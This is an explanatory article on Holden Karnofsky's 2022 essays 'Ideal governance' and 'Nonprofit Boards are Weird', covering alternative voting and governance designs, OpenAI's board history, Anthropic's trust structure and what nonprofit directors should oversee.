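# Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essays "Ideal governance" and "Nonprofit Boards are Weird," and how they were reread after the OpenAI board crisis

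## Background: who Karnofsky is, and who controls companies and nonprofits

Holden Karnofsky spent most of his career deciding where philanthropic money should go, and now works on safety planning at the AI company Anthropic. In 2022 he published two essays on his blog, Cold Takes, about how organisations ought to be governed. The April essay, "Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)", is about which system of rules one would choose for an organisation if starting from scratch. The June essay, "Nonprofit Boards are Weird", is about the people who formally run charities and other nonprofits. Both essays gained new readers in November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Karnofsky had sat on that board for about four years.

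Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those where it thinks a donation does the most good. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* article, which still listed Karnofsky as one of the organisation's five board members that year. Through this work he has known boards as the head of an organisation with a board above him, as a director, and as a funder of organisations with their own boards.

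In the April essay, Karnofsky also reported conversations with the heads of more than three unnamed organisations that were trying to design a new structure and had struggled to find a satisfactory one. His example was a company whose AI might turn out to be an ordinary commercial product or might change the world permanently. The usual structures looked poor for such a company.

### Shareholders, boards and founders

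In a standard corporation, the shareholders, who have one vote per share, elect a board of directors, which formally controls the company. The board decides by majority, and its most important decision is usually whom to appoint as chief executive officer (CEO), the person who runs the company day to day. The board can dismiss a CEO who does badly, and the shareholders can elect a different board if the directors do badly. The company's written rules, called the articles of incorporation and the bylaws, set out who decides what, how directors get their seats and how the rules can change.

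A standard nonprofit has no shareholders or other owners, and its board of directors is normally the highest authority, within the law and the bylaws. The board usually elects its own members. When a director leaves, the remaining directors choose a successor, and they often also vote on whether to renew one another's terms. But some nonprofits, including many professional associations, have members who elect the directors, and in the United States a state attorney general can step in if directors misuse a charity's assets. Karnofsky remarked in April 2022 that "a simple board majority can do literally anything" (a majority is five people on a board of nine), and he developed the thought at length in June.

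Founder-controlled companies, in which one or two people hold enough votes to decide every election of directors, are common in the technology industry. Founders can keep control by keeping most of the shares, but a growing company has to sell shares to raise money, so founders often hold a special class of share with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with 15% of the shares has about 64% of the votes, and anything above roughly 9.1% of the shares is enough for a majority. On paper, the board can still dismiss the CEO, but if the CEO is the founder, the CEO can replace the board. Karnofsky described the outcome as "essentially a dictatorship" and thought it was less than ideal.

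A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

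A company's legal form determines what its directors must consider, but not who chooses them. A public benefit corporation, for example, can be controlled by ordinary shareholders, a dominant founder, or a nonprofit parent.

### OpenAI's structure up to 2022

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, its founders had also considered a government project, which they thought infeasible, and a venture-funded startup. They rejected the startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. They set out to raise $1 billion. It is unclear whether they did, but even that would not have covered the cost of training ever larger models. So in 2019 they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit that private investors could put money into.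 Platformer compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the corporation that earns revenue from the Firefox browser.

OpenAI still had this structure in 2022. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could appoint or dismiss its CEO. Investors in the subsidiary, including Microsoft, stood to share in its profits, but they could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, because a nonprofit has no shares to vote with. The directors' job was to put safe AI development ahead of any concern about money.

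(OpenAI has since changed. It completed a for-profit conversion in October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and security practices in both.)

Outsiders had some trouble finding out who the directors were. The day after the board fired Altman, Loeber pieced together its membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, using archived web pages and Form 990 filings, the annual tax returns of American nonprofits. According to the timeline, the board had nine members throughout 2022. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, the CEO of Quora; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former congressman;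 Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI.

Sources disagree about when Zilis joined OpenAI's board. In March 2019 OpenAI named her as a director in a blog post, but its new homepage, published the same day, listed Sue Yoon and not Zilis. The tax filing for the end of that year also listed Yoon. Loeber wondered whether the blog post was a mistake. Zilis later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had invited her onto the board, and according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* she joined in 2020. A 2020 start fits the filings better than it fits the blog post. By her account, Altman invited a director who would help oversee him, which is an example of how nonprofit boards fill their seats. Karnofsky's appointment is much better documented.

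### The 2017 grant and the board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it saw fit. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

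Open Philanthropy cared more about the seat than the money. It wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within about 20 years, the organisations building it would have far more influence on events than those that only studied the risks. Outside academia and government, it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It also considered plans for ten or more years ahead very unreliable, and expected a close working relationship to help it react to whatever happened better than any particular line of research would.

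Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy did not assume that everyone would agree. OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely when it launched, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, but it said it would not be surprised by new ones.

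According to the published account, OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. This is a little different from OpenAI selling a board seat, as people sometimes describe it. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an anonymous contributor recalled that Altman's invitation was friendly and that Open Philanthropy was free to decline it. The discussion also briefly describes Karnofsky as a director who made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. This is thin evidence, and the contributor conceded that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, but the part about the money is consistent with what Open Philanthropy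 published at the time.

Karnofsky briefly held one of only four votes on OpenAI's board. When OpenAI (2018) announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving the board, the remaining directors were Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. Karnofsky was the only one of them who had not co-founded OpenAI. Hoffman joined in March and D'Angelo in April, and by the end of 2020 Karnofsky had one vote in eight.

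It seems no one meant the arrangement to last indefinitely. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years" so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The exchange appears in the forum post *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* Open Philanthropy had planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, to judge whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing AI risk and whether its own involvement was helping. Karnofsky stayed until 2021 and left for a different reason.

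### The conflict of interest and the departure

The 2017 grant announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei, by then both at OpenAI, were among a group of employees who left in late 2020 to found Anthropic (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*). These ties then connected Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, with a competitor.

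According to Loeber, Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. There was no press release. The exact date is unknown, but his name disappeared from the list of directors on OpenAI's website between October and November. If these dates are right, he stayed on the board for most of a year after the Amodeis left to build a rival.

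Toner's name appeared on the website over the same weeks. OpenAI (2021) had announced her appointment on September 8, and she had formerly worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred from this that Karnofsky had picked her to take over his seat. Commenters on effective altruism forums have guessed the same, and some have guessed that he also chose McCauley, who joined in November 2018 according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The question attracts interest because Toner and McCauley were two of the four directors who fired Altman. Toner and Karnofsky had both worked at Open Philanthropy, and the dates are suggestive, so it would be unsurprising if he had recommended her. But that would not show that he had a right to appoint her. Loeber's inference also relied on the seat being permanent, which fits poorly with Karnofsky's "few years". The evidence that he chose McCauley is weaker still.

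### Karnofsky's interest in Anthropic

When Karnofsky wrote the two essays, he had been off OpenAI's board for well under a year, and his wife was a founder of Anthropic, a competing AI company. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Mathews and Goldman that he joined the company himself in January 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he described his job as advising Anthropic on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI. Much of the work concerns the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of protocols for managing the dangers of powerful models. His title is "member of technical staff", which almost everyone at the company shares, and he reports to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

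The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that the family's stake was worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, which now looks far too low. After Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares at about $14 billion, most of which the founders have promised to give away. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that worries about his incentives were "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect anyone to take his word for it. He also said the conflict of interest was one of his reasons for joining Anthropic, because a nonprofit's main asset is its neutrality and he could not have offered any.

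Karnofsky's household also has an interest in how Anthropic is governed. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and chairs its board. Under the structure described in Anthropic's filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders, including Amodei, will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, will elect a majority of the board. Amodei's roles are relevant when weighing Karnofsky's views on how an AI company should divide power between founders, investors and outsiders.

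## April 2022: "Ideal governance," its call for research and what answered it

In "Ideal governance", Karnofsky asked which rules a country, company, charity or informal association should choose when starting from scratch. He wanted options very different from anything in common use, not a comparison of, say, presidential and parliamentary government. He knew of little literature that offered such options.

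He thought the choice mattered a lot because an organisation makes it roughly once. Short of a revolution, any later change has to follow the rules already in place.

### Why Karnofsky wanted an answer

Karnofsky's most pressing reason for wanting this research was AI companies, and he went through four ways to control one. Ordinary shareholder control would give the largest investors decisions that might change the world. A nonprofit board would shut investors out, which makes it hard to raise money, and he found nonprofit governance odd in ways he took up again in June. If one or two founders kept a majority of the votes, they would answer to nobody. The last option was to copy a government and offer everyone in the world a vote, through some system of representation with checks and balances. He thought this was a poor fit for a small, young company whose work few people know about or understand.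 A company could start with something simpler and broaden its structure as it grew powerful, but he had no answer for when and how it should switch.

Karnofsky had mostly seen founders take a common structure, make a few changes and hope to sort out the rest later. He thought this was the right approach given how little anyone knew, but it made him nervous because a structure gets harder to redesign as more people acquire a stake in it.

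Karnofsky also suggested a long-shot use for this research. New countries appear rarely, perhaps after an existing state collapses or, one day, when people settle in space, and he expected their constitutions to look much like present ones. If researchers had by then agreed on a few unusual designs worth trying, one new state might try them and others could learn from the result. He suspected that governments' policies resemble one another for the same reason their constitutions do, and he listed ideas he thought had hardly been tried anywhere, including land value taxes, charter cities and drug decriminalisation. He slightly overstated the last of these, since Portugal decriminalised the possession of drugs for personal use in 2001, but this doesn't affect his point about constitutions.

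The remaining reason was philosophical, and he warned readers that they might want to skip it. It concerned moral uncertainty, the problem of deciding what to do when more than one ethical theory seems partly convincing. Suppose someone is 20% convinced that preventing human extinction matters far more than anything else, and 80% convinced of a common-sense view that favours some unrelated cause. One way to decide is to imagine a parliament with 20 members for the extinction view and 80 for the common-sense view. Under majority rule, though, the 80 win every vote, so the 20 have no influence.

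Karnofsky thought this "moral parliament" was the most reasonable approach he had seen. He preferred it to the main alternative, which scores each action under every theory, weights the scores by one's confidence in each theory, and picks the action with the highest total. He saw a person torn between moral views as much like a group of citizens who must decide together, so better rules for parliaments might also be better rules for making up one's mind.

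### Proportional chances voting

Toby Newberry and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a rule called proportional chances voting, which gives the 20 some power. The members negotiate and then vote, and a lottery picks the winner. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

If 70 members out of 100 support a bill and 30 oppose it, the bill passes under majority rule, and the 70 have no reason to offer anyone anything. Under proportional chances voting, the bill has only a 70% chance of passing. If ten opponents offer to switch sides in return for an amendment, accepting would raise the chance to 80%, so the 70 have a reason to consider the offer.

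Suppose the original bill is worth 1 to the majority and no bill is worth 0. A 70% chance of the original is then worth 0.7, and an 80% chance of an amended bill worth *v* is worth 0.8*v*. The majority gains from the deal if *v* is above 0.875, which means the amendment must remove less than an eighth of the bill's value to them. The ten opponents make the bill more likely to pass by switching, so they gain only if the amendment removes more than an eighth of the harm they expect from the bill. A deal therefore needs an amendment that matters more to the ten than to the 70, which is the sort of compromise one would hope for.

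Karnofsky noted in a footnote that people who lose the draw might ask for the same vote again, or for a vote on something very similar. A side with 30% of the votes that could insist on three draws would win at least one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.657). Members who expect repeats also have less reason to compromise beforehand. The majority could also ask for a repeat after a loss, so no result would be final.

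A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, described the lottery more simply as drawing one ballot at random and using it to decide, since an option with 70 of 100 votes then has a 70% chance of winning. Newberry and Ord had acknowledged this themselves, and the political theorist Ben Saunders had defended a version of the idea in 2010. The commenter's partial answer to the problem of repeated votes was that the voters need not control the timetable. In Newberry and Ord's example, the members vote on what someone called Kira should eat for dinner, and a vote comes up when Kira gets hungry. A separate body could also set the schedule. This works well for dinner and annual budgets, but less well for a question that can come back under another name, because someone then has to rule on whether a new motion is really the old one.

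### The other designs

Several of the other designs on Karnofsky's list try to make decision-makers both representative and well informed. Most voters have little time to study a question, and the people who have studied it may represent hardly anyone. One of these designs is sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lot. Instead of holding a national election for president, the United States could pick 1,000 citizens at random, perhaps pay them to spend several months considering the choice, and then let them vote. A random sample would resemble the country, and its members would have much more reason to study the candidates because each would have one vote in a thousand instead of one in many millions.

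Futarchy would choose policies through prediction markets, where traders bet on how well each policy would achieve an agreed goal and the policy with the best odds takes effect. A milder version would give extra votes to representatives whose past forecasts had come true. Karnofsky expected this to be difficult, because any method of scoring people's judgement can itself become something political groups fight to control.

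Other designs would stop a bare majority from taking everything. If Congress has $1 trillion to spend, a coalition with 51% of the votes controls all of it. Under proportional decision-making, each representative would control an equal share, so a coalition with 20% of the votes would direct $200 billion. Quadratic voting takes account of how strongly people feel. Voters get a budget of credits to spread over several questions, and casting one vote on a question takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine, so people have a reason to concentrate their votes only on questions they care a lot about.

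Karnofsky also wanted ways to keep people and rules from becoming permanent. Under soft term limits, a representative would need a larger supermajority to win each further term, so an outstanding one could stay on. Periodic resets are more drastic. Every so many years, voters would choose a new constitution from the ten drafts with the most signatures. The new constitution could not abolish the resets, but a supermajority could prevent one, and a larger supermajority could end them for good.

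### The research he asked for, and the replies

Karnofsky could not say which of these ideas to combine, or how, and he wished there were specialists who could. He asked readers to point him to new designs and to two kinds of research. One was theory in the style of economics, deriving the best structure from assumptions about what voters know, how well they reason and what serves their interests. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, covers part of this. But he knew of nobody who used such methods to study whether a legislature should have one chamber or ten, or whether changing a constitution should require a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or consensus.

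The other was case studies of unusual structures in companies, co-operatives, shared houses and school lunch tables. (His own table had adopted a constitution when he was 13. As he remembered it, a different person had near-dictatorial power each day.) He thought researchers would learn more by collecting reports of what went wrong than by measuring how some feature of a board affects profits.

Karnofsky expected informal power to make such research tricky. How an organisation works depends a lot on who is in charge and on its habits, so it may work quite differently from what its constitution describes. He still thought the written rules mattered, because they can greatly affect how informal power works.

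The replies on the forum were helpful but scattered. An investor who had been a director of three companies and a trustee of four nonprofits wrote that companies had generally not tried unusual structures because the law did not allow it. This is too strong, since Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has recognised public benefit corporations since 2013 and lets companies create special classes of shares with their own voting rights. But a designer has to begin with the forms the law offers, and so can't start entirely from scratch.

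Another commenter recommended the work of Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, often under rules they make themselves. This is close to the qualitative research that Karnofsky wanted, and it had existed for decades, so the literature contained more relevant work than he had thought. It may not carry over easily to AI, because a fishery has a known group of users, while an AI company's decisions could affect everybody.

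A commenter also suggested civil nuclear power as a model. International bodies, national regulators and operating companies all work to prevent one very unlikely and very bad event, and the commenter thought they did so surprisingly well. The commenter granted that engineers understand reactors better than anyone understands advanced AI. Still, the example is a useful corrective, because the essay deals almost entirely with rules inside an organisation and hardly at all with outside inspectors.

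A commenter complained that people interested in governance concentrate too much on voting methods, much as animal charities concentrate on pets when most animal suffering happens on farms. The complaint applied to Karnofsky's own list. Voting is the part of the system that everyone sees, but independent courts, the power to remove corrupt leaders and the way leaders choose ministers may matter as much, and the commenter had never seen anyone try to rank them. The complaint seems right for AI companies, because quadratic voting does not help with the hard questions there, which are who should have a vote and who can remove the CEO.

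### Later work on unusual company structures

Soon afterwards, a post on the same forum defended a field called "AI ideal governance", which Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, had identified in a 2018 research agenda, four years before Karnofsky's essay. The post cites the essay and uses sortition as an example of an ideal that need not be utopian, since part of its appeal is that it allows for people's failings. Most of the post answers objections to thinking about ideals at all. It argues that a blueprint need not force one way of life on everyone, because it can cover institutions and leave private life alone. It also argues that planning is useful even if AI is too unpredictable for the plan to be used, because planning helps people work out what they want. The post mentions, as a question for the field, what a private laboratory committed to safety should put in its constitution,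 but does not try to answer it.

Legal scholars have come closer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, started from the OpenAI crisis and asked whether unusual structures can make AI companies safer. Their best evidence came from companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark. Because the foundation's board picks its own successors and no shareholder can hold it to account, standard theory predicts that such companies will do badly. Most studies find that they do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on whether they do more good.

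McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic could have merit, but warned that one company's caution achieves little if its competitors continue regardless, and that regulators may relax because they think the companies are restraining themselves. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested letting employees, AI safety organisations or the government choose some of the directors, so that the board doesn't choose all its own members.

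In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026), both at Harvard, were not reassured by the Danish example. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so it wants the company to make money, as investors do. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, might require it to give up a profitable product. Fried and Reiter knew of only three companies that had taken investors' money and let people who choose their own successors overrule those investors for the sake of a conflicting mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

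When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board on which nine of the 11 directors would choose their own successors. The board would protect the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the CEO and controlled the finances. For two decades any disputes stayed private. Then, in July 2021, the board announced against Unilever's wishes that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the ice cream was also on sale in the occupied Palestinian territories. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to the business there, so the board's attempt to end the sales helped to secure them. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the independent directors soon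 had to leave under the new parent company's rules.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and also set back their own mission. They read the OpenAI crisis the same way and expect few companies to copy either arrangement.

The paper generalises from only three companies, and the damage at Ben & Jerry's is hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. The arrangement had lasted for 20 years, and by the board's account it saved a Vermont factory from closure in 2008. Fried has also disclosed work as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper is still valuable because Ben & Jerry's is a good example of directors who answered to nobody and did too much. Most critics had worried that directors with a mission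 would do too little. An unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note of 2025, for example, concluded that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

This is very nearly the kind of case study Karnofsky asked for. But neither Fried and Reiter nor McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention him, and the OpenAI crisis is enough to explain lawyers' interest in the subject.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried a structure that combines three of the options Karnofsky weighed. Investors own shares, the founders hold a narrow majority of the general votes, and a trust that appoints its own members, rather like a nonprofit board, elects most of the directors. The structure includes none of the stranger designs on his list. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, a year after the essay, but the timing is not evidence that the essay influenced it.

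According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, though it has sometimes had fewer. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest appointment in October. Shortly before Anthropic went public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven seats on the company's board. The trust was entitled to fill four of them and had left one vacant.

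A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's legal advisers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful. The advisers called this provision a "failsafe" and the trust itself "a kind of modest experiment".

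Fried and Reiter call the same provision a "kill switch". They think it makes a repeat of Ben & Jerry's much less likely, because trustees who go too far can lose their power. It also weakens the trustees when they have good reason to resist investors. It was hard for outsiders to judge how much. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter did not know what majority was needed to use the provision, and in October loops noted that the trust agreement was still not public.

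*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The listing came with a larger role for the founders, whose special share lets them elect the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, a provision meant to protect stockholders from the trustees also lets insiders overrule them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough of the founders have left. KSL reported that after most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board will take longer.

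## June 2022: why Karnofsky found nonprofit boards weird, and what he wanted from them

In the April essay, Karnofsky mentioned nonprofit boards only in passing, as an odd way to control an organisation. In June, he explained in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* what he found odd about them and what he thought a good director should do.

The typical board he described has three to ten members, most of whom have other jobs. They meet every few months, hear updates from the staff and approve things like the budget. Despite their formal power, they rarely vote on anything contentious, and employees may never have spoken to them. When directors ask a lot of questions, they usually seem to be wasting everyone's time, but they often seem not to be paying attention when something happens that needs a board.

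Karnofsky based these opinions on experience. He was then on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's, though more than half of his opinions came from dealing with the boards of organisations it funded. He didn't name these organisations, and said that anything that looked like a dig at one was about at least three. People at more than one organisation who read a draft thought he meant theirs. This suggests that the pattern he described is common, but readers can't check any of his cases or tell how many good boards he had seen.

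Karnofsky used "weird" to mean that nonprofit boards have frictions that most supervisory relationships do not. He did not claim that a better structure exists. He had no experience of for-profit boards, but guessed that about half of what he wrote would apply to them and that they were about half as weird.

### The ownership model

Karnofsky thought that any task goes best when one person "owns" it, which requires four things. The owner has the power to make the decisions and enough time and attention to make them well, which Karnofsky called engagement. The owner is also responsible, meaning everyone agrees that the owner should get the credit or the blame, and accountable, meaning the owner faces consequences if the task goes badly. In an ordinary company, the CEO mostly has all four for the whole company, and each manager mostly has them for some part of it.

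A nonprofit board has the power, but its members may spend only a few hours a year on the job, so they know little about the organisation. Karnofsky thinks this is also true of for-profit directors. A 2015 Stanford study cited by Nonprofit Quarterly offers some support beyond his own experience. It found that directors often lack a solid understanding of their organisation's mission and strategy.

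On both for-profit and nonprofit boards, it is unclear which director should look into a given problem, so each may wait for another to do it. But for-profit directors at least know that they are jointly responsible for the company's financial value. Nonprofit directors have a mission statement, which is often vague, and they may disagree about what it means.

The biggest difference is that a nonprofit has no shareholders to answer to. Karnofsky considered the objection that shareholders are also powerful and inattentive. He answered that shareholders have their own money at stake and make up for their inattention by electing representatives they can replace. Nonprofit directors have the same role as those representatives, but usually only their fellow directors can replace them.

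A commenter who had served on about ten boards over 16 years agreed with most of this but thought the title should have been about *poorly governing* boards. The commenter guessed that 30% to 70% of boards govern poorly and said the rest avoid these problems with well-known techniques. For example, an organisation's bylaws can let outsiders or members remove directors, and this is best written in at the start because boards seldom give up power later. A strategic plan can give directors a more definite way to measure progress than the mission does, and staff can review the board.

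Karnofsky broadly agreed with these suggestions, but replied that they were partial fixes that often caused problems of their own, though they were often worth it. He had seen few boards that answered to anyone outside, and had mostly not dealt with membership organisations.

Another commenter pointed to the national effective altruism associations in France, Norway and Germany, whose members elect the board every year or two. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The commenter admitted that members often know too little to judge a director, and that elections can favour charming candidates. Karnofsky thought elections could suit some organisations but asked who would vote in the others.

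A former director of a student housing co-operative described one way to make a board accountable. Each of the co-operative's four houses elected one director, the residents as a whole elected two more, and outside institutions that the co-operative wanted to stay friendly with appointed the last two. This would be harder to copy at a charity that hands out mosquito nets in six countries, for example. Still, Karnofsky's "zero accountability" describes a common default that founders can change.

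### Hoffman's three lights

Karnofsky had looked for a good account of what directors are supposed to do and found very little. He skimmed about ten books, and the best was Ram Charan's *Boards That Lead*, which is about companies. When he asked prospective directors in interviews how they would know a CEO was doing badly, they tended to say they didn't know and ask what he thought.

He found the clearest view in an interview with Reid Hoffman, then one of OpenAI's directors. Hoffman sorts a board's relationship with its CEO into three states. Under a green light, the CEO makes the decisions and the board only advises, though the CEO should discuss very big decisions, such as selling the company, with the board first. Under a red light, the board has decided it needs a new CEO, though the old one may still be in the job and may not know yet.

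Yellow means the board has doubts. Hoffman thought inexperienced boards handle this state worst because they let it go on indefinitely. A CEO the board only half trusts can't run the company properly. The directors should agree that they are in yellow, agree on what would move them to green or red, and set a time limit.

Karnofsky liked this advice, which tells directors how to act on their opinion of the CEO, but he thought they also had work to do when that opinion was good. A CEO everyone trusts might still propose a contract that takes away some of the board's authority, or suggest a friend as the next director. A board that did nothing but advise a trusted CEO would allow both.

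### The core duties

Karnofsky listed four matters on which the board should lead rather than rely on the CEO's judgement. The most important is evaluating the CEO's performance. A company with a bad CEO will usually lose money or annoy its shareholders, but a nonprofit's CEO can raise plenty of money while doing a terrible job at the mission. He thought that if the board didn't notice this, probably nobody would.

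The board must also protect its own powers. A CEO might sign an agreement that requires a third party's permission for future decisions, move major assets to an organisation the board doesn't control, or rewrite the mission statement or bylaws. Karnofsky's example of a transfer came from his own experience, when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell. The CEO's interests may differ from the board's in these cases, so directors should not simply defer to the CEO.

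The board should also attend to risks that a new CEO could not undo. It can replace a CEO who performs badly, but if the organisation goes bankrupt there may be nothing left to run. Finally, the board should decide who joins and leaves it and assess how well each director is doing, because a CEO who picks the directors is choosing his or her own supervisors.

Several replies disputed the idea that only the board can hold a CEO to account. One commenter said that large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly. Grayden (2022), in *Introducing the EA Good Governance Project*, made a similar point about effective altruist organisations, where a few donors provide much of the money and often end up doing the board's job. Julia Wise and Ozzie Gooen (2023), in *Advice for EA boards*, noted that a main funder can force out a leader by threatening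 to withdraw its funding, even if it has no representative on the board. The main funder they had in mind was Open Philanthropy, so it is a little surprising that Karnofsky gave funders' power so little weight.

But a funder may care only about its own grant. A retired management consultant described a government agency with over a dozen grants and about 20 administrators who reported to the various funders. When a new director asked the administrators for summaries useful to the whole agency, many refused, and some complained to city council members, who took their side. The funders' demands had made the agency harder for its director to run. Someone still has to ask whether the whole organisation is doing well, and a board is better placed to do that than a dozen separate funders.

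Founder-led groups are a harder case. A commenter argued that many nonprofits are one person's project, and that without the founder they become a "zombie org" and probably die soon after. On this view, the board's job is to close the organisation in an orderly way once its donors would want that, and otherwise to be supportive or neutral. This fits Karnofsky's aims, since closing a failing organisation can serve its mission, but it means the directors can't assume they will be able to find a successor.

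### When a decision is big enough

Directors who watch for every possible risk will soon be running the organisation themselves, so Karnofsky gave rough thresholds in a footnote for what deserves serious attention. A financial decision qualifies if it adds at least 10 percentage points to the chance that the organisation runs out of money and has to close. Moving about a third or more of its valuable assets outside the board's control also qualifies, as does doubling or halving the workforce.

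A literacy charity, for example, might have a 5% chance of going bankrupt in the next three years. The CEO wants to open a second centre, which would raise the chance to 12%. That more than doubles the risk but adds only seven percentage points, so the directors can give their opinion and leave the decision to the CEO. If the CEO also wanted to buy the building, and the two plans together would raise the chance to 18%, the increase would be 13 points and the directors should look into it properly.

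The CEO could, without much discussion, put $500,000 into a sister organisation that mainly collects donations in Canada. The board should examine a transfer of $4 million to a new charity with its own board, because that exceeds $3 million, a third of the charity's assets. The CEO can decide to grow from 40 employees to 55, but the board should also be involved in growing to 80 or shrinking to 20. Crossing a threshold means only that the directors should examine the decision, and they may well approve it.

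The thresholds can fail if directors apply them to one decision at a time. Two decisions that each add seven points would raise the risk of bankruptcy from 5% to 19%, though neither meets the ten-point threshold. Three transfers, each of 30% of the remaining assets, would reduce the charity's $9 million to about $3.1 million. Directors would have to keep a running total. They would also need some way to check the estimates, which will usually come from the CEO's staff.

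Karnofsky offered these numbers as judgement calls rather than a formula. He suggested that a board could also begin by setting aside about an hour of full-board time a year for such questions, and spend more if around a third of the directors, or three of the seven at the literacy charity, think something is important. He also thought a board should act if an auditor had found serious problems with the financial controls, if there was no audit, or if an organisation at real risk of bad publicity had no plan for a crisis. It shouldn't get involved just because some spending looks unwise or a director can imagine a critical newspaper article.

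### Staying out of the way, and the test for directors

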